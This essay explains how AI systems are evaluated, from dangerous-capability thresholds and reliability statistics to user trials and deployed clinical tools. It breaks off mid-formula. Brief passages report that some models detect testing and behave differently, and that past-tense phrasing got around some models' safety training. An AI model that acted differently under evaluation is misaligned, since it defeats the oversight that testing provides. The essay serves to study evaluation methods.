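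Evaluators try hard to make the model succeed by giving it suitable tools and many attempts. They may also test a version that the developer has not trained to refuse, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They then compare the results with a threshold that the developer set beforehand.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers attach "if-then" commitments to these thresholds. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The developer assesses the risk that remains with these safeguards in place, often by having people try to get past them.

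A model's success on a test is stronger evidence than its failure. If a model breaks into the test network, it has the ability to do so, but a failure may mean that it lacks the ability or that the evaluators used the wrong prompt or gave up too early. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This seems the right response to an inconclusive test when the possible harm is so large, though the safeguards are an unnecessary burden if the model turns out to be harmless.

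Bengio and colleagues also point out that these company frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit numerical limit on risk. This is understandable, because a score on a hacking test can't be converted into an expected number of attacks without knowing how many people would try, what they would target and how well the targets defend themselves. Those are facts about the system's use, which hasn't begun before release.

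### How much testing it takes to prove that failures are rare

Evaluators who see no failures at all still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that a perfect record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

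(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Demonstrating aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours.

For driverless cars, the best-known calculation comes from RAND, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse. The answer is

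3 ÷ (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles.

To show that its cars' death rate is below a set limit, a company would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require recording about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 400 years. More common failures require much less driving to test. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate.

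Engineers knew about this problem long before anyone applied it to driverless cars. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. They also examined whether testers could save time by extrapolating from how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. For six experimental programs, they calculated that just finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

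Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question from the point of view of an observer who starts with no opinion about the system. If it has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance that it will run for another t hours at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours of testing without failure justifies only even odds that the system will run another thousand hours without failing. The same holds for a billion hours.

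An observer could start with a more favourable opinion, for instance because the company has a good record. But Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record gives only limited confidence. If a company's last n products all met the target, the observer's probability that the next one will is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For ten products this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the new product misses the target, which may be extremely strict. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is often hard to establish for software.

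An exception is a system that testers can run much faster than it runs in service. Butler and Finelli were concerned with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs per second in service, so testers can hardly run them faster. If a system gets only one input a day in service but testers can run one every tenth of a second, the expected wait for the first failure falls from over a million years to about 16 months. Many high-risk AI systems are closer to this second case; for example, a model could read a hospital's scans from the past year in an afternoon.

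Correct answers are then in short supply. Those 16 months of testing would use more than 400 million inputs, and somebody would have to judge every output. In practice a developer may have 3,000 scans with a reliable diagnosis. If the model makes no dangerous errors on them, its rate of such errors could still be 1 in 1,000, or 50 a year at a hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year. That may be acceptable if radiologists currently make more. Tests of the system alone can therefore be quite informative about moderately rare errors, if the stored cases resemble the ones the hospital will see.

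Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at the debate after 20 years and thought their main message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but there was now doubt about whether the simulator was accurate and whether the software that marked the answers could be trusted. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

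All these calculations require the system and its use to stay the same. Strigini agreed with RAND's conclusion but made this point about its estimate in a mailing-list post quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, shows why this condition matters. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. But the company accumulated those miles over several years of carrying passengers, not in a test before release, and RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies.

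Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene. The cars' very good record on city streets did not show how they would handle construction zones at high speed. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers could not predict software's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, and did not know how to measure the difference between environments.

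### Why scores and results in the field differ

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's performance in tests before release and its performance in the real world. The gap arises partly because many benchmarks poorly measure what they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can sometimes find the right option by a shortcut, such as ruling out the implausible ones. It can't do this when a clerk asks about a dispatch rule without listing possible answers.

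Contamination is another cause, and the FDA has also recognised it as a problem. A model that saw a benchmark's questions in training may score higher than it would on new questions testing the same knowledge. Learning aviation rules from public manuals doesn't cause this problem, because that knowledge is also useful at work. Brooker and Hughes are preparing a harder set of questions that they do not intend to publish, but this means outsiders won't be able to check the answer key for mistakes.

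Even a clean, well-designed test may not measure what goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. This is weaker evidence that benchmarks miss problems, because a good score does not imply zero errors across that many conversations. The warmth experiment is more worrying, because a company might well make its chatbot friendlier, repeat the benchmark, and see no problem.

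Testers also can't foresee everything that users will try. Researchers found that they could get around some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently than in real use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Why a test can understate what a model can do

The errors described so far mostly make a system look better than it is, but users may achieve more with a model than its testers did. Pre-Flight, for example, gives models no documents to consult. An airline could connect its assistant to the American regulations, which are public, and the assistant would probably do much better on the topic where the tested models did worst.

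According to Bengio and colleagues, a growing share of recent progress comes from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power before it answers. A test result therefore applies to the model with the tools and computing power it had during the test. If a company later improves the software around the model, a reassuring result from a dangerous-capability evaluation may be out of date even though the model itself has not changed.

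The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

A hacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked and can keep trying, so the 65% is the more accurate estimate for that user. A patient who asks a medical question once can't tell whether the answer is correct, so the single-attempt score of 10% is about right. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities should therefore use the best tools and budget an attacker could plausibly have, while evaluators of a product should test it in the form that ordinary customers will get.

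### Tests that start from real use

If the right test depends on who will use a system and how, evaluators can find that out before writing the test. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this, developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. Experts from the American financial sector completed a worksheet about how their organisations use or might use AI. Its six entries are the use case, the sector, the people who use the system or are otherwise affected, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad effects, and the measures of success.

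The experts' examples included drafting credit memos, supporting internal call centres and preparing suspicious activity reports, in which banks alert the authorities to possible financial crime. Choong and colleagues then used a language model to expand the examples, in three stages, into 107 detailed scenarios. People reviewed the titles and descriptions first, then the users, risks and measures, and finally the full narratives and the purpose of each evaluation.

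A scenario of this kind can change what a tester looks for. A suspicious activity report might score well on a general writing test for being clear and complete, but a tester who has listed everyone affected is more likely to check whether the system has accused the wrong customer. Using the same worksheet entries for every sector should also make it easier to see whether two evaluations tested comparable things.

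The scenarios still need realistic data and a scoring method before they can be used as tests, and banks are reluctant to share such data. Choong and colleagues describe the work as preparation for later evaluations, so it is not yet known whether scores based on these scenarios predict performance at a bank better than existing benchmarks do. The procedure also relies on experts' knowledge of how people in their sector work, so a worksheet would include an undisclosed use, such as a recruiter pasting CVs into a chatbot, only if one of the experts had heard about it.

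## Evidence from experiments with people using the system

A worksheet can list everyone a bank's AI system affects, but researchers have to run a user study to find out whether a clerk will notice that a draft report accuses the wrong customer. These studies usually include a second group that does the same work without the system.

### Four designs

| Design | What researchers hold constant | What they leave out |
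|---|---|---|
| Simulator trial: pilots fly the same flight and meet the same failure | The aircraft, the weather and the moment of failure | Real danger, fatigue, and some of the surprise, since crews in a simulator expect trouble |
| Human-factors test: users attempt the tasks in which a mistake would be dangerous | The tasks and the finished device | Whether decisions improve, and most rare mistakes |
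| Randomised trial of assisted against unassisted work | The cases, the instructions and the scoring | Real consequences, since the cases are usually written or already closed |
| Randomised trial of patient outcomes | Very little, though random assignment makes the groups alike on average | Rare harms, and anything that appears after follow-up ends |

A simulator lets researchers stage a failure that nobody would risk in flight, and repeat it exactly for every crew. But if the simulated scenario omits the alarms that would accompany a real failure, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX, crews will seem better at handling the failure than they are.

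Hospitals that choose to use a new system differ from those that don't. Early buyers may have more money and better-trained staff, for example. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so researchers can estimate the system's effect by comparing the results of the groups with and without it. A benchmark can't measure this effect because it tests the system alone. A system can score 95% on a benchmark and still not improve people's results, because they ignore it or would have done as well with a search engine.

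### The Oxford chatbot study

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found something similar with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

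The participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose how to respond and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, which used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

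| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right response when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. At that ratio, if one in three chatbot users named a relevant condition, nearly one in two people in the control group would.

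Some of the loss occurred because users didn't give the chatbots all the necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete message. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. This helps explain why the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the doctors' text, but only about 69% of the time in conversation.

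The rest of the loss came after the chatbots had given a useful answer. On average they suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were right. The conditions that users listed were right 38.7% of the time, so users chose barely better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

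Benchmark scores would have done little to predict users' poor results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions to match the scenarios, and the models typically reached the pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions but its users had a success rate below 20%.

The much-quoted gap between 95% and 34.5% should be interpreted with care, though. The models read a tidy summary that few patients could write, so users could not realistically have matched 95%. What to do next also matters more to most patients than the name of the disease, and the models alone were right about that only 56.3% of the time, which makes the gap about 12 points instead of 60. The participants were also acting, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic. The comparison with the control group is harder to dismiss, because both groups acted out the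 same scenarios.

### Newer models and real symptoms

Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with 2026 models. The closest study is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial with 6,360 people that compared DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with a search engine. The trial ended in July 2025, but no results seem to have been published.

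In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested letting the chatbot lead the conversation as one possible remedy. Over ten months, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described symptoms they actually had to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user steer, and the other four kept asking questions before they settled on a diagnosis. The questioning versions were about 28% more accurate on average, judged by whether their five most likely diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the participant.

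That supports the idea that chatbots fail partly because users leave things out. It doesn't show whether users make good use of the answer, because Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, scored the chatbot's list and not the participants' decisions. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, which the researchers couldn't verify. On 517 of these cases the chatbot's lists also beat those of doctors, but the doctors only read the transcripts and couldn't ask their own questions.

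Google has also tried a chatbot in a clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians supervised every conversation and did not need to stop any under the preset safety rules, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. There was no comparison group. By the 3 ÷ n rule, even with no stops in 98 conversations, as many as about one in 33 could need stopping.

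### Trials in which the system helped

The biggest success so far is probably MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists usually read every scan. In the trial, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped with detection. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women were screened with AI and 52,872 without.

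The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction, which is stronger than the data allow. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. Treating these as ordinary random counts, the 95% range for the ratio of the two rates is roughly

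(1.55 ÷ 1.76) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)), or 0.65 to 1.18.

AI-supported screening might therefore lead to anything from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, and it did. ecancer also reports 44% less reading work for radiologists and, in an earlier analysis, 29% more cancers found at screening. Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

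MASAI probably went better than the Oxford study partly because nobody had to describe anything to the software. It received the whole scan, and trained radiologists used its output. Training may also explain the result in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial in which 68 students diagnosed patients' cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students presumably know which details to give a model and can tell plausible suggestions from implausible ones.

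*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an assistant built on GPT-4o in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The trial followed patients until their treatment had worked or failed, so it is the kind of prospective study that comes last on the FDA's list of ways to confirm performance. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, typed their notes as usual. The assistant read the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

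The researchers randomised the 103 officers instead of their 9,691 patients, since an officer who has seen the advice for one patient can't forget it when treating the next. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues therefore assumed that they would need 1.5 times as many patients as a trial that randomised patients individually, which made their target of 9,000 patients equivalent to about 6,000 in such a trial.

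Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. But the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics; one clinic had 329 patients with the assistant and 24 without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions and the range includes no effect, so any benefit to patients was too small for this trial to detect.

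The officers' records did improve. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the assistant, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Better records may not have changed much for patients who would have recovered anyway. The officers also left a lot of good advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only about 20% of these cases, and in 72% the experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified.

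### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the trials so far, the researchers hoped that participants would succeed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help people with almost no laboratory experience do work that could be dangerous if misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five laboratory tasks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen such requests.

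The researchers chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, and leading models outperform experts on some of those benchmarks. Yet only four participants with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without access (6.6%). Over the eight weeks, participants with access became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

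This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished. The 95% range for the ratio of success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the chance of success without the trial detecting it. People with the models did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so some modest help is more likely than none.

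A study of computer-based biology tasks from the same month produced an apparently opposite result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Even in this study, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

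The two results are compatible if written help is more useful for answering written questions than for doing the work by hand. A government worried about weapons should give more weight to the laboratory trial, because it is closer to what an attacker would have to do. But by December 2026 the models it tested were well over a year old, so it gives little reassurance about current models, which may be better both at biology and at working out what the user has done wrong.

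### What a short trial misses

Volunteers are not a random sample of users. The Oxford participants earned £2.25 each for an online task, a weaker incentive than fear for one's health. A determined attacker might practise for much longer than the students in the laboratory.

Trials are also slow compared with the technology. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026, though much of that delay was unavoidable because these cancers take up to two years to appear. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" that later models may well exceed. Findings about people probably last longer than findings about models. For example, patients still don't know which symptoms matter, even though GPT-4o is no longer among the leading models.

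Cost is the main obstacle to measuring health outcomes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates of treatment failure without and with the system. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group. A fall from 2% to 1%, the effect that the Kenyan trial was looking for, takes about 2,300 per group. A fall from 2% to 1.6%, which would still be worth having at four US cents per patient for the model, takes about 17,300. With the same allowance for patients who share an officer, that comes to some 52,000 patients in all. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000.

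**Over-reliance** is hard to see in a trial that reports only average accuracy. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases, then starts accepting every answer from a model that is right in 86. The doctor's accuracy rises from 70% to 86%, but the doctor now gets all 14 of the model's errors wrong, including perhaps ten cases they would have got right alone. If drift later lowers the model's accuracy to 60%, the doctor's accuracy also falls to 60%, below the 70% they achieved without the model.

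Researchers can measure this by including cases where they know the model is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 16 questions each about skin conditions. The invitation did not mention that the model's answer or citations were wrong on some questions. The physicians became more accurate overall, but relied on the model when they shouldn't have. The Kenyan officers had the opposite problem of ignoring good advice. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists with AI did no better than radiologists without it, and worse than the AI alone. In all these cases, people had trouble telling when the system was right, which a higher benchmark score would not fix by itself.

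Reliance can also change with experience. Someone who has seen a model give 200 good answers will probably check the next one less carefully, but few trials last long enough to show this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design trials in which people use an algorithm many times.

**Loss of skill** would take longer still to appear. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that sustained reliance on the assistant could erode officers' abilities, but their trial enrolled patients for less than three months and did not test for this. A suitable test would be to switch the system off after a year and compare the unaided work of people who had used it with that of people who hadn't. A hospital needs to know the result before it relies on staff to catch the system's errors, because using the system may weaken the skills they need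 to do so.

### When a simulated user can stand in for a real one

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often use *simulated users*, language models instructed to play a customer or patient. Bean and colleagues ran 300 conversations of this kind using their own scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also did well in different scenarios than people did, so developers couldn't have used the simulation even to find the scenarios most likely to cause trouble.

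Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks such as changing a flight. For each of several behaviours, they scored how closely the simulator's rate M matched the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H).

For example, if people complained in 10% of conversations and a simulator complained in 2%, the similarity score would be 33. Zhou and colleagues averaged such scores with measures of how well the simulators matched people's success rates and opinions of the service. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

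The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at once, and when the system made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. This made the tested system look more successful than it was with real people. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

Developers also cannot correct the simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulators overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. It also found that changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to nine percentage points, and that the errors were larger for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard American English.

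Human evaluators gave the simulated patients in *VeriSim* (2026) an average of 4.05 out of 5 for realism, but a simulator can produce convincing conversations and still wrongly predict how often real patients succeed. Comparing simulated results with those of real users whose data was not used to build the simulator is a more useful check.

Simulators do better on that check after training on real conversations. In *ChatBench* (2025), researchers trained a simulator on people's conversations with AI about 237 questions and tested it on 159 others. Before training, it failed to reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do, but afterwards its results were much closer to people's actual results. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports a similar improvement in predicting how users rate an assistant, based on 909 conversations about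 maths tutoring and document writing.

A developer with many conversations from its own users could reasonably train a simulator on them and use it to compare two versions of a product. It would still need real people for a new kind of task or a new group of users. It also has no such conversations before the first release, when a regulator most wants evidence.

Before that release, simulated users can still help screen out systems that aren't ready for a trial. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) proposes this use and describes a test in which resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patients about 60 difficult cases. The physicians reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%. The simulated patients were surely imperfect, but they were the same for both groups, so a gap that wide is a good reason to improve the models before real patients talk to them.

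## Evidence from systems in service

Once patients or passengers depend on a system, records of what happens to them are evidence for assessing it. Researchers can study results at hospitals that use the system, and the law can require companies to report accidents. Operators keep records such as mileage and insurance claims for their own purposes, and AI companies keep logs of what people ask their models. But this evidence rarely comes from an experiment, so it often doesn't show what caused a bad result or how often the system fails relative to how much it is used.

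### Epic's sepsis model and its successor

Researchers at the University of Michigan evaluated Epic's sepsis model at the university's own hospitals, where it was in use. In a 2021 paper, they reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Billing codes are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill, and a warning is only useful if it comes early enough. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

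Another result from Michigan probably matters more to a hospital than the AUC. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time. Those are the patients an alert could most obviously have helped. The model's performance also varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies, the lowest of which is worse than guessing.

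In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

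| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But a hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's threshold would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases, so the results from one site are a poor basis for setting up the model at another. The figures also exclude patients who became septic in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there (0.6 × 0.7), though staff may have recognised many of the excluded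 patients without help.

False alarms are still common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

Accuracy is harder to measure once the alerts are switched on. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm may be counted as correct. A correct alert can also be counted as false if it leads to treatment that prevents the organ damage that would have confirmed it. The number of sepsis cases did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance. However, all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so this comparison did not include a period without alerts.

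According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one, which had by then faced four years of published criticism. Wong and colleagues did not study whether either version reduces deaths.

### Bayesian Health's claim about deaths

Bayesian Health, an American company, claims that its sepsis system saves lives. Hospitals used the system for years before the FDA cleared it on 30 April 2026. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* explains that many sepsis tools have operated as general decision support, without FDA review.

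In its press release, Bayesian Health (2026) claims only that sepsis patients are 18% less likely to die in hospital "when clinicians act on Bayesian's alerts in time". The figure comes from a five-hospital study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. Its main comparison was between septic patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours and those whose alert nobody had confirmed by then. All of the nearly 7,000 patients in the comparison had triggered an alert, so it did not compare patients with and without the system. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group whose alerts were confirmed within three hours.

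Nobody decided at random which alerts would get a quick response, so whatever made the staff quick may also have helped the patients in other ways. Suppose that the alerts do nothing at all, and that 500 septic patients trigger one on quiet shifts and 500 on busy shifts. On quiet shifts, staff confirm 90% of alerts in time and 12% of the patients die. On busy shifts, they confirm 40% and 18% die. Mortality among patients with a timely confirmation is then

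(450 × 0.12 + 200 × 0.18) ÷ 650 ≈ 13.8%,

and among the others it is

(50 × 0.12 + 300 × 0.18) ÷ 350 ≈ 17.1%.

In this example, staffing explains the entire gap of 3.3 points, or 19%. The inputs are invented to reproduce the published result, and nobody has shown that staffing was the real cause. Adjusting for how ill patients were when they arrived would not remove this gap, because patients on both kinds of shift could be equally ill.

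The bias could also make the system seem less useful than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look worst. Early treatment of sepsis helps, so good alerts quite plausibly save some lives. But the study cannot show how many of the promptly confirmed patients would have been treated promptly anyway, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know that.

People who repeat the claim tend to leave out its condition. Cleveland Clinic (2025), which uses the system, announced that the model's performance and high adoption "led to an 18% relative reduction in mortality". MemorialCare, a Californian hospital group, told MedCity News about a 3.6-point reduction "when providers engage" with the alert, which is the same kind of comparison. A hospital group could get a better answer by switching the system on ward by ward in random order and comparing all septic patients,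 including those whose alerts staff ignored.

The FDA did not rely on the mortality claim. The summary that the FDA (2026) published with its clearance describes a study of 7,732 hospital visits in which doctors reviewed the records to decide who had sepsis. The system flagged 185 of the 233 septic patients within 24 hours of onset, or 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). It missed the company's own target, which was for the lower end of this interval to exceed 80%. The FDA still cleared it, based on its overall performance compared with an earlier sepsis product.

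Of 1,895 flags, 11.7% were correct. According to the press release, physicians confirmed one alert in three, but confirmation on the ward is a looser standard than a later review of the whole record. The system flagged 185 patients with sepsis in time and 784 patients without sepsis, so about 19% of these patients were septic. That is in the same range as the figure for Epic's new version, though the two studies defined sepsis differently.

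### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Researchers can also learn a lot by watching systems in use. Google developed a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can blind people with diabetes. It had done about as well as specialists on stored images. In 2018 and 2019, Google researchers visited 11 Thai clinics where nurses were using it, and published their observations in 2020.

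In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low to grade. Few clinics had a room that staff could darken to widen patients' pupils, so many photographs came out dim. Nurses could sometimes see that the visible part of the eye was healthy, but the rules required them to refer the patient to a specialist, who might be hours away. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. Some nurses warned patients about the possible journey, and some of those patients then declined to take part in the study.

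Tests on stored images usually leave out the images nobody can grade. If a system finds 90% of cases in gradable images but can't grade 21% of images, it finds 0.79 × 0.9 = 71% of all cases, assuming disease is equally common in both groups. Finding the rest depends on whether patients travel for an examination. The system was no less accurate than before on the images it graded, and better lighting would probably have helped patients more than a better model.

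A larger 2022 study of the same system in Thailand found that it detected about 91% of sight-threatening cases. Nearly a third of patients received a referral because of disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. A health service would need to know the referral rate before deciding how many specialists to hire.

### Why mandatory reports are hard to count

The Thai findings depended on a company that let observers in and published awkward results. Mandatory reports do not need that kind of goodwill, but they need somebody to notice the failure. The expected number of reports about a system is

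R = N × f × d × r,

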